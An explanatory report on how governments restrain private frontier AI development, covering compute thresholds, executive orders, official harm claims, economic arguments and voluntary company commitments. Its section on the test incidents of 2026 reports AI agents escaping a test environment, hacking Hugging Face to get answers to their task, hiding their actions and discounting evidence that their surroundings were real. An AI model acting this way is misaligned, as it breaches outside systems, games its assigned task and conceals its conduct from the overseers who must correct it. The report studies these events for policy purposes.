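# How governments restrain private development of advanced AI

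## What can be regulated in the making of an AI model

A small number of private companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and for most of the field's history few laws applied specifically to that work. Governments began to limit it in the 2020s. They have obtained public promises from the companies, issued executive orders, imposed export controls, passed or drafted statutes, and enforced older fraud and privacy laws against AI firms. Some legislators want to ban the most advanced systems. How much each measure restrains a company depends on its legal force and on which part of the company's work it covers.

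Current AI models are very large sets of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a computer adjusts during training until the model turns inputs such as questions into useful outputs such as text or code. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System for Frontier AI Models*, puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly in the lead. Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft also develop frontier models in the United States, as do DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China.

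This concentration is mostly due to money, since hardly anyone else can pay for as much computing power as the leading developers use. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, a standard data-center processor for AI, at the end of 2025. Google DeepMind was using about 1.6 million (the figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million), Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's frontier laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) 0.6 million.

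*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that only a few companies can carry out a frontier training run, and only once or twice a year, so a rule aimed at those runs leaves the rest of the industry alone. The small number of companies also gives their home government unusual reach. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) observed that American decisions matter most because the most advanced models come from the United States.

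### From chips to customers

Developers need computing hardware before they can train a model. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Leaked figures in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips (the generation before the H100) for 90 to 100 days. A project of that size is hard to hide from the data centre's owner. A government can therefore intervene before a model exists, by restricting chip sales or requiring cloud companies to identify their large customers, much as banks must. These measures can also affect other uses of AI hardware, though. The five largest developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of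 2025, based on estimates in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Much of the remainder probably runs recommendation systems, image generators and smaller language models.

The next stage is training, which begins with pre-training. In this phase, the longest for most models on record, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection. In post-training the developer refines the model, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. A government can require the developer to give notice of a training run, assess the risks, protect the weights against theft or, under a licensing rule, apply for permission. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research center, estimates that a developer knows one to three weeks before the final pre-training run starts that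 the model will cross a given size. It adds that notice at this stage has limited value for judging risk because there is no trained model to examine yet.

A company can use a trained model internally before releasing it, and a rule that applies only on public release does not cover this period. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), a law on frontier models, requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. In Europe, some internal use already counts as putting a model on the market, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, for instance when the company needs the model to provide a service to others.

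Governments have intervened most visibly at the release of a model. A state can require tests or published safety information at this point, or try to stop the release. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models, Fable and Mythos, out of public access, and two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall published weights once people have downloaded them.

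After a model's release, customers connect it to databases, web browsers and other programs, and the resulting system can do more than the model alone. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, a language model equipped with a code browser and a debugger, was the first such system to find a previously unknown security flaw in software. In *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) use this case to argue that regulators can learn less and less about what people will later do with a model by examining it before release. They would keep the rules on models and add rules for the systems built on them, for AI agents, for cloud services and for the developer as an organization. Existing fraud and privacy laws also apply mainly after release, as do duties to report accidents.

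### Promises, orders, rules and statutes

Four things largely define a measure at any stage of this sequence: whom it covers, what triggers it, what the company must do, and what happens if the company doesn't comply. A measure may cover every developer or only those with large revenues. The trigger may be the size of a training run, a release, an accident, or an official's judgment that a model is dangerous. The company may have to publish a document or wait for permission. If it doesn't comply, it may be fined or ordered to withdraw the model, or it may suffer only embarrassment.

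That last possibility is the normal one for a voluntary commitment, a company's public promise to a government with no penalty of its own. Governments can get such promises quickly and without a vote, but companies carry them out unevenly. When the California Legislature passed its law, it found that the major developers already published safety frameworks but that some were not reporting consistently or fully enough to protect the public, so it made such reporting compulsory.

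An executive order is a written directive from the US president. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021) explains that an order has legal effect only if it rests on the president's own constitutional powers or on power delegated by Congress, and that a later president can generally revoke it. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* describes how George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors to tell employees that they need not join a union. Bill Clinton revoked the requirement in 1993, George W. Bush restored it in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked it again in 2009. Donald Trump likewise revoked Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI, which required companies to report their largest training runs.

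An agency rule is slower to make and harder to remove. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026) sets out the usual steps. The agency publishes a proposal, typically takes public comments for at least 30 days, responds to them in a final version, and then waits at least another 30 days before the rule takes effect. A valid rule binds people as a statute does. A court can strike it down if the agency acted arbitrarily or beyond its powers, and Congress can overturn it through a fast-track procedure. Agencies may skip notice and comment for some matters, including military and foreign affairs functions.

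A statute is a law that a legislature passes. Agencies get their power to make rules from statutes, and a statute remains in force until the legislature repeals it or a court strikes it down. In the United States, both Congress and state legislatures can pass statutes on AI, and a federal statute can override state law, which is called preemption.

In practice these categories overlap. Axios described American policy in mid-2026 as a series of interventions with individual companies, outside formal rulemaking and with few published standards. The Center for American Progress, a critic of the Trump administration, argues that the administration's testing program for frontier models is voluntary in name only, because every developer had seen what happened to Anthropic. The claim about pressure is partly an inference, since OpenAI's motives for agreeing to limit GPT-5.6 are not public, but it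 is a reasonable one. It suggests that what happens to a company that refuses a measure indicates the measure's force better than its legal name does.

Measures also differ in timing. Licensing and pre-release testing apply before anyone is harmed. Lawsuits, prosecutions and most incident reports come afterward, although a report of one accident may help prevent the next. Acting afterward has advantages, since there is an actual injury to examine and developers whose products hurt nobody are left alone. The case for acting earlier, according to Erben and colleagues, is that some harms from AI may be severe or irreversible once a model is in use. But a government that acts early must rely on a forecast, and it needs something it can measure before the harm occurs.

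### Counting operations

Governments usually base their rules on the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. A compute threshold is the number of training operations (single additions or multiplications) above which a rule applies to a model. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 (a one followed by 25 zeros), while California's law and several American proposals use 10^26.

The European Commission (2025), in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, gives developers a simple estimate for ordinary large language models:

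operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. The six in the formula is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token in training. Making a prediction takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the parameters afterward takes about four more. The formula assumes a "dense" model, one that uses all its parameters on every token.

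Take a model with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens:

6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26

This model passes both thresholds. A model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens comes out lower:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25

That is above the European threshold and far below the American one. The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%. An error of that size would not change the result for the smaller model, but it could put the larger one below the American threshold, since 30% less than 1.2 × 10^26 is 0.84 × 10^26.

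Developers can also count operations from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve in practice. The leaked figures for GPT-4, combined with the speed and 50% utilization that the Commission assumes in one of its examples with A100 chips, give about 3 × 10^25 operations. Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators ask for both estimates, because a large gap between them would be a sign of misreporting. The check is currently weak. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compared three jurisdictions and found that all rely on figures the companies report themselves.

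A more basic problem is that the operation count has become a poorer guide to what a model can do. The formula covers only pre-training. The European and Californian rules tell developers to add later reinforcement learning, but they count every operation equally, though some add far more capability than others. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with policy staff at Google DeepMind, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. o1 was probably GPT-4o with extra training in reasoning, which the paper guesses took less than a tenth of the computation used in pre-training. With that training and more computing time to answer, the score on a hard science test rose from 48% to 77%. The two models' total operation counts would be almost the same.

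A developer can train a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher" model, a method known as distillation. Under the Commission's guidelines, the computation used to train the teacher does not count toward the student's total. DistilBERT, an early and much smaller example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training computation.

The thresholds also exclude the computation a model uses when it answers. A model that works through a problem at length, or tries it many times and picks the best attempt, can match a bigger model that answers immediately. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a capability that would need 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 in one that uses more computation when it answers. Goemans and colleagues cite a real case in which a model with only 4 billion parameters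 performed about as well as much stronger reasoning models when given a new method of combining its attempts.

The appropriate threshold also changes over time. Better methods reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability each year, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Meanwhile, the leading companies keep spending more, and Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, it rises from 10^25 to 10^26 in about 17 months. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models, including some that are no longer near the frontier, which is a reason to raise it. Erben and colleagues favored raising the European threshold to 10^26 so that officials could concentrate on the ten or twenty most advanced models.

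Legislators still use training computation as a measure because the alternatives are worse for their purposes. A company can estimate the figure before training begins, an outsider can in principle check it without seeing trade secrets, and a high threshold picks out firms that can afford to comply. Training computation is also still linked to a model's ability, strongly for predicting text and much more loosely for any particular task. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts prepared for the state's governor, concluded that such thresholds work best as a simple first filter for deciding whom to examine more closely, and should not be used alone. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) similarly warns against tying a rule to pre-training when other uses of computation are becoming more important.

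The laws in force partly reflect this advice. The European Commission can apply the stricter rules to a model below the threshold if it judges the model capable enough, and a company with a model above the threshold can argue that those rules should not apply to it. California imposes its heaviest duties only on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Its legislature acknowledged in the law that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose a catastrophic risk too, and that it may then have to legislate again.

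## The harms officials cite, and the case against restraint

The right restriction depends on the harm it is meant to prevent, and American officials have named a long and changing list of harms since 2023. A threshold of 10^26 operations is a sensible filter for very capable models that might help someone attack a power grid. It is nearly useless against fraud, because a scammer can write convincing letters with a much smaller model.

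### How the official reasons changed

On May 4, 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris and senior officials met the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google. The White House (2023) account of the meeting listed risks to safety, security, civil rights, privacy, jobs and democratic values. Harris (2023), in *Statement by the Vice President After Meeting with CEOs*, linked these risks to older ones, such as online scams against the elderly and Russian interference in the 2016 election. She told the executives that they had an "ethical, moral, and legal responsibility" for the safety of their products.

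That October, President Joe Biden turned these concerns into *Executive Order 14110* (2023). Its purpose section lists fraud, discrimination, disinformation, displaced workers, stifled competition and threats to national security. One of its eight principles deals with discrimination in hiring, housing and health care. Another deals with privacy, which the order says is at risk because AI makes it easier to work out people's identities, locations and habits from scattered data. The definition of the models that most concerned the administration also mentions biological weapons, cyberattacks and evading human control through deception. The order thus already included the dangers that dominated debate in 2026, among many others.

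Donald Trump revoked the order on returning to office in January 2025. In a replacement order (Federal Register, 2025), he told officials to review everything the government had done under the old one. Kratsios (2026), the head of the White House science office, recalled in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* that Vice President J.D. Vance had used the previous year's summit in Paris to turn the conversation "from safety to opportunity."

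Trump returned to the risks in June 2026, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability. His *Executive Order 14409* (2026), published in the Federal Register, refers to "new national security considerations," and most of its instructions concern the defense of computer systems. Its purpose section does not mention jobs, privacy or discrimination. The order directs the attorney general to prioritize enforcing laws on identity fraud, computer crime and wire fraud against people who use AI to break into computers, rather than against developers.

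### Reasons given in Congress

Members of Congress have cited a longer list of harms, with job loss near the top in both parties. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, warned of "millions of Americans out of work" in a speech his office published as *Senator Hawley Warns ‘AI Threatens the Working Man’ at NatCon5* (2025). Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent who sits with the Democrats, released a staff report in October 2025 that warned of nearly 100 million lost American jobs, according to *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026).

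The evidence in these documents is mostly predictions by business leaders. Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill, would halt construction of AI data centers until Congress passes protective laws. Its findings quote Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who said AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years. They also quote Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, who expected AI to automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months, and Jim Farley of Ford, who expected half of white-collar jobs to disappear within a decade. The forecasts differ widely, and two of the three come from people who sell AI and gain if customers believe it can replace staff.

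Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, was more careful in a July 2026 speech, published by his office as *On the Senate Floor, Warner Unveils Comprehensive AI Agenda* (2026). He said Congress had "remarkably little visibility" into AI's effect on hiring, wages and displacement. He and Hawley had already proposed a bill to collect that data, and in the speech he also proposed a retraining fund.

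Officials speak less passionately about fraud and privacy but agree more about them. Warner argued that AI makes it easier to produce convincing fraud, violate privacy and exploit children, and he promised to reintroduce a bill requiring financial regulators to deal with AI-generated content that could disrupt markets. Officials now talk about harm to children much more than they did in 2023. Hawley called it the "lodestar" for rules on AI, citing a teenager's suicide after conversations with ChatGPT. Discrimination now gets less attention. Biden devoted a separate principle to it, but Warner's speech leaves it out despite covering almost everything else.

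Trump's order and the Democrats have most in common on cyber misuse. Warner worries that the models that speed up science can also find weaknesses in software, and that a hostile state might steal those models. Fear of biological misuse appeared earlier in official documents but is vaguer. Biden was concerned that a model might let non-experts make weapons. In September 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, pointed to the use of AI to create new viruses and inferred that AI could help produce a weapon that kills tens of millions. That is a large inference, because specialists who make a virus with AI's help have skills and equipment that most would-be attackers lack.

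Officials raise two different concerns about power. Biden and Warner worried about competition, because a few dominant firms could use their control of chips, cloud services and data to shut out rivals, or could become gatekeepers for the AI agents that shop and bank for people. Hawley and Sanders are concerned about political power. *Hawley Keynotes American Compass New World Gala* (2026), from Sen. Josh Hawley's office, quotes his speech as saying AI would gather power "into the fewest hands the world has ever seen." Sanders calls the companies' owners oligarchs.

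Loss of control was the last of these fears to become a central political concern. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had tried to define it in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill that would make developers submit advanced models for testing. Their definition covers an AI system that subverts its own shutdown. It also covers one that merely "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators," which, read literally, would include a customer service chatbot that offers an unauthorized refund.

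### The test incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, officials gained real cases to cite. More than a thousand OpenAI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, escaped a closed environment during a safety exercise. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that they hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find answers to their assignment, and tried to hide their actions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to Sen. Bernie Sanders's office in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (September 3, 2026). Anthropic and Meta also acknowledged that their models had entered other companies' systems. Anthropic's review, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), adds that its models had been told they were in a simulation,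 but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. This looks more like recklessness than rebellion, though the distinction matters little to the companies whose systems were breached.

Sanders and Casar used the incidents to argue for a permanent ban on superintelligence (AI that surpasses human intelligence) and a pause in advanced AI development until a new regulator has written rules. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, had a narrower bill that would require a "kill switch" for powerful models. In posts quoted in Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), Trump called the general alarm about AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The Republican speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, thought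 the companies could police themselves.

Two weeks later Trump used the same terms to announce an accord with the companies, according to the headline of Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord includes independent audits and protections against "unintended system access," according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The protections look like a response to the summer's incidents, so even an administration that dismissed the alarm seems to have accepted some of the reasons for it.

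Sanders went further on December 2 and declared AI a national emergency on the Senate floor. The declaration had no legal effect, since only a president can make one, but he plans to bring back his bill, and Democrats will control both chambers from January. He still spoke of lost jobs, but his emphasis had shifted to human survival, as Curi (2026) reported from his prepared text in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency*. A Politico poll cited by Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, suggests that many Americans share this concern, with about two in three seeing at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity.

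### The economic argument for intervention

Officials rarely explain their reasoning in full, but much of it fits a standard economic argument. A market will supply too little safety if companies do not bear the full cost of accidents, if competition puts careful companies at a disadvantage, and if buyers cannot tell a safe product from a dangerous one.

The cost of accidents is the easiest of these to illustrate. The break-in at Hugging Face harmed a company other than the one running the test. Suppose a safety test costs $100 million and removes a 1% chance of an accident that would do $50 billion of damage:

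value to society = 0.01 × $50 billion = $500 million

If courts would make the developer pay only $5 billion of that damage, the sum looks different from inside the company:

value to the developer = 0.01 × $5 billion = $50 million

The test is well worth doing, but the developer saves money by skipping it. An opponent of new rules can fairly answer that courts should make developers pay in full for the harm they cause. That works for moderate accidents, but a company cannot pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth.

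A developer that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't. The findings in Sanders's moratorium bill contain some evidence that the leading companies see it this way. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies would pause too, and Amodei favored trying to slow down if other countries did. These statements commit them to little, since the condition may never be met. Caution could also attract customers. Warner believes the country should build the most trusted models as well as the best ones, and if customers chose models based on trust, the market would reward careful developers without help from Congress.

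But customers would have to know which models to trust. Biden's order cited AI's "opacity and complexity" and called for standardized tests before use. Casar's complaint that AI is "less regulated than the average food truck" makes a similar point, since diners cannot see into the kitchen and rely on an inspector. The problem is smaller for large buyers such as banks and hospitals, which can test a model on their own work. Even they cannot easily learn what the model would do for a criminal, and they have little reason to pay to find out.

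Someone who accepts all this must still decide which policy instrument to use. Damage that companies don't pay for is an argument for stricter liability, a race is an argument for a rule that binds all competitors at once, and ignorance among buyers is an argument for published tests. Job loss is harder to match to a remedy in this way, because a company may replace its clerks with a perfectly safe model, and its customers may gain from lower prices. The case for protecting the clerks is mainly about who should share in the gains, which a safety test doesn't address.

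### The case against restraint

The most direct objection is that restraint deprives people of the benefits of better AI. When Sanders and Casar announced their bill, Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, replied in an ITIF (2026) statement that more capable systems could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. These losses are real even though nobody can identify the patients who would have recovered. In July 2023, Harris rejected the "false choice" between innovation and protection, according to The American Presidency Project's *Readout of Vice President Harris's Meeting* (2023). Her answer is too simple, because some rules do delay useful products. A more convincing answer is that the loss depends on the rule. Castro's argument against a ban has much less force against a proposal like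 Warner's for voluntary incident reports, modeled on aviation, where airlines can share their mistakes and continue to fly.

Another objection to restraint is competition with China. Johnson said that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge. In May 2026, Trump called off a signing ceremony for an earlier version of the June order because, Newsday reported, he did not want to get in the way of the American lead. If only American developers stop, Chinese ones can catch up and the danger remains. Sanders wants the government to seek international agreements, and his moratorium bill would also bar exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws. It is unclear whether China would agree, so the objection to a pause by one country stands.

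This argument is much weaker against ordinary safety rules. Since 2023, China has required public generative AI services to pass a security assessment and register with the state before release, as Turner Loesel (2026) describes in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*, an article for the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida. Chinese developers have remained competitive under those rules. Warner adds that a lead is worth little if a rival can steal the model, so security rules may help preserve that lead.

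Rules can also protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. A $5 million audit could bankrupt a startup but would barely affect a giant, and large companies have the lobbyists to shape the details. The danger is greater if legislators let the industry draft the rules first. Senator Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, suggested roughly this approach, in which the industry would work out how to regulate itself and Congress could "codify some" of the results. Legislators can respond by sparing small firms the heaviest duties, as California does. The objection matters less at the frontier, where the cost of computing power already keeps out most newcomers.

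Others think it is too early for restraint. Thresholds based on training computation began to go out of date within a few years of their adoption, and Warner's admission about employment data shows how little legislators know about a harm they often mention. Sanders conceded in his December speech that the experts' fears might be misplaced, but said he would "rather be safe than sorry." That reasoning alone would justify banning any technology for which someone can imagine a catastrophe, so it needs some estimate of the odds. His moratorium bill cites the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a "10 to 20 percent chance" of extinction, which is a personal judgment.

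Hawley and Blumenthal's bill offers a better answer, which is to give legislators more information before they commit themselves. The Energy Department would test advanced models and send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, and the program would expire after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The program would also restrict developers, since any that refused to take part could not release their models. Warner wants to act early because Congress waited to act on social media until the problems were obvious, which he regards as a mistake.

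The last objection is that officials could abuse their power over AI companies. Loesel argued in May 2026 that a government able to block a company's revenue can extract concessions. It might first ask for safeguards against hacking, then later ask why a model disagrees with federal policy. He points to China, where a light registration requirement grew into a license that depends partly on "core socialist values." The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank with very different politics from Loesel's, has similar fears about Trump. It imagines the White House giving one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election, or holding back a model to help a competitor in which the president's family has invested.

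Those examples are hypothetical, but the administration did reportedly keep its framework for reviewing frontier models secret after finishing it in August. On September 9, a group of advocates asked Trump to release it in the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI).

Loesel's remedy was to keep testing voluntary, through the Commerce Department's existing center for AI standards. The department's use of export controls against Anthropic a month later counts against this remedy. It came only ten days after Trump had signed an order disclaiming any licensing requirement, and it required no new statute. Trump wrote in September that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies."

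The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, have a bill that would require large developers to publish their safety frameworks. Trahan also wants oversight to sit in the Commerce Department, "where the public can see it." These proposals could fail in practice, and a determined president might get around them. Still, the fear of abuse is now a better argument for a carefully limited law than for no law, because officials intervened without one.

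### Which instruments address which harms

The table separates measures that already apply from those that members of Congress have proposed or announced. It covers the main instruments only.

| Harm | In force or agreed | Proposed in Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Job loss | No federal limit on developers | Warner and Hawley's data collection; Warner's retraining fund; Sanders's data center moratorium |
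| Fraud | Criminal and consumer protection law | Warner's bill on AI content in financial markets |
| Privacy | Existing privacy and consumer protection law | Warner's planned standards for AI agents |
| Cyber misuse | Voluntary testing under the 2026 order; export controls; California and EU rules for frontier models | Warner's mandatory testing |
| Biological misuse | California and EU rules for frontier models | Hawley and Blumenthal's testing program; Obernolte and Trahan's safety frameworks |
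| Loss of control | California and EU rules for frontier models; the voluntary accord of September 2026 | Hawley and Blumenthal's testing program; Lieu and Moran's kill switch; Sanders and Casar's ban |
| Concentration of power | General competition law | Warner's planned competition rules for AI agents |

Officials have done the least about job loss and concentration of power relative to how often they cite them. Most proposals on jobs would measure the damage or help people cope with it. The exception is Sanders's moratorium, which would halt construction until Congress had put policies in place to prevent displacement. Hawley and Sanders both object to the concentration of political power, but even the proposals to address it are limited. Warner's rules would let people choose among AI agents, but the same few companies could still own the underlying models.

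## Voluntary commitments by AI companies

Leading AI companies have made three major sets of safety promises to governments since 2023, most recently in the accord that Trump announced in September 2026. Governments can get such promises with little effort. Officials invite a few executives, agree on a text with them, and announce it with the companies' names on it. No agency has to show that it has the authority to require the promises. In return, the companies get credit for acting responsibly, some influence over the wording, and perhaps a delay in laws they would like less.

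A commitment that every company will sign tends to be vague. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists what else can go wrong: a company may decline to take part, sign and do nothing, keep only part of its promise, or keep it in a way outsiders cannot confirm. The public may meanwhile believe the company has changed its behavior when it hasn't.

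Outsiders can check whether a company kept a promise only if the promise specifies a definite action and a date, and if they can see some evidence of the result. For example, they can find out whether a company hired an auditor by the date it promised. The 2023 signatories promised to support "advancing AI safety research," which a single published paper might satisfy.

Even a checkable promise needs pressure behind it, usually the prospect of a law if companies break the promise. A company can also lose customers or staff over bad publicity, and it may violate consumer protection law if it publicly promises one thing and does another. Since June 2026, when the Commerce Department forced two Anthropic models out of public access, companies have also known that the government can act against them without a new law.

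### The White House promises of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first set of promises in July 2023, less than three months after Harris met the chief executives. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

The companies made eight commitments. They would test their models by red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find out what harm it can do, and share information about risks with one another and with governments. They would protect unreleased model weights from theft and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They would develop watermarks or similar marks for AI-generated sound and images, and publish reports on what their models could and could not do. They would also research harms to society, such as bias and loss of privacy, and use AI to work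 on problems such as climate change and cancer.

The July text covered only models more powerful than any already released, including GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. A company somewhat behind the leaders could therefore have kept releasing models without the commitments ever applying. In September the White House changed the test to models more powerful than the company's own best, which made more sense for the new signatories.

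The promises were supposed to last until regulations on the same subjects came into force. They remained in place after Trump repealed Biden's executive order, since nobody withdrew them, but the White House never set up a way to monitor them. Wang and colleagues independently checked whether companies had kept them. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators based on the commitments' own wording, such as whether the company has a program to detect insider threats. A company earned a point for an indicator only if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

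The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30 (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 4 points (13%), although it had signed only five months before the cutoff.

The averages for individual commitments are more informative. The companies averaged 17% on protecting model weights, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. They averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, which is surprising because such rewards only work if people know about them. The average for marking AI-generated content was 92%, but half of the companies got full points automatically because they made no models that generate sound or images. The other eight averaged 84%, still the highest result for any commitment. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave a federal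 institute access to their models. All 16 companies described their models' capabilities, which they would do anyway to attract customers.

The overall score hides some of these differences. Public reporting accounts for 7 of the 30 indicators and weight security for only 3, so a company could fail all 3 and still score 90%. For someone mainly worried that a hostile state will steal a model, the relevant figure is the 17% for weight security rather than the 53% overall.

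The scores also do not measure conduct directly. The companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, so some may have kept other promises without saying so, and they have good reasons not to describe in detail how they guard model weights. The scores are probably too low for this reason, but they are also generous because the researchers gave credit for any reasonable step, even when the company also did something that worked against it. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because of its work with child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

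The study also can't show whether signing changed anything. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September signatories 45%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' ordinary business was already closer to the promises, which seems likely. Some of the September signatories hardly developed models of their own and had few model weights to protect.

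An earlier check by MIT Technology Review, which Wang and colleagues describe, relied on the companies' own accounts. After one year, a reporter asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six answered. They had made progress on red-teaming, watermarks and safety research, but less on sharing information, reporting to the public and rewarding outsiders. The two checks used quite different evidence and largely agree, so the general picture is more believable than it would be from either alone.

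### The Seoul commitments and the promise to stop

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments obtained the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from 16 companies. Unlike the 2023 promises, these commitments set out what a company should do if its tests revealed a serious danger. The companies on the White House list had all been North American or British, while the new group included most of the large American developers, including xAI, as well as Mistral AI of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu AI of China.

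Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define thresholds, meaning levels of risk that the company would consider intolerable without adequate safeguards, and explain how the company would stay below them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below those thresholds.

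Anyone can check whether a company has posted its framework on its website by the deadline. The promise to stop is much harder to check because each company sets its own thresholds, runs or commissions its own tests, and judges for itself whether its safeguards are adequate. A company that never wants to stop can set the threshold high or describe it loosely.

Many of the frameworks were loose. Researchers at SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates the risk management of AI developers, graded 12 of them in 2025 against 65 criteria from safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Most companies had set no numerical limit on the risk they would accept, and most had not specified the capabilities at which they would pause development. These scores are not comparable with the 53% for the White House promises, because Wang and colleagues looked for evidence that companies had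 done what they said, while SaferAI assessed the quality of their published plans. A company could keep its Seoul promise to publish a framework and still score badly.

The best-known promise to stop came from Anthropic, whose 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind their capabilities. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped this unilateral commitment, arguing that if one careful developer stopped while others went ahead, the less careful ones would set the pace and the world might end up less safe.

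That argument has some merit, since it reflects the race problem described earlier. But the competition already existed in 2023, and a promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company. Anthropic at least changed its policy openly, so outsiders could see what it had given up, whereas a company with a vaguer promise could have reinterpreted it in private. No government had a remedy in either case, because the company was free to withdraw its promise.

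### The accord of September 2026

The White House sought new commitments five weeks before the midterm elections, after models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had broken into outside systems during tests and voters had noticed. The Straits Times cited a mid-September Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development.

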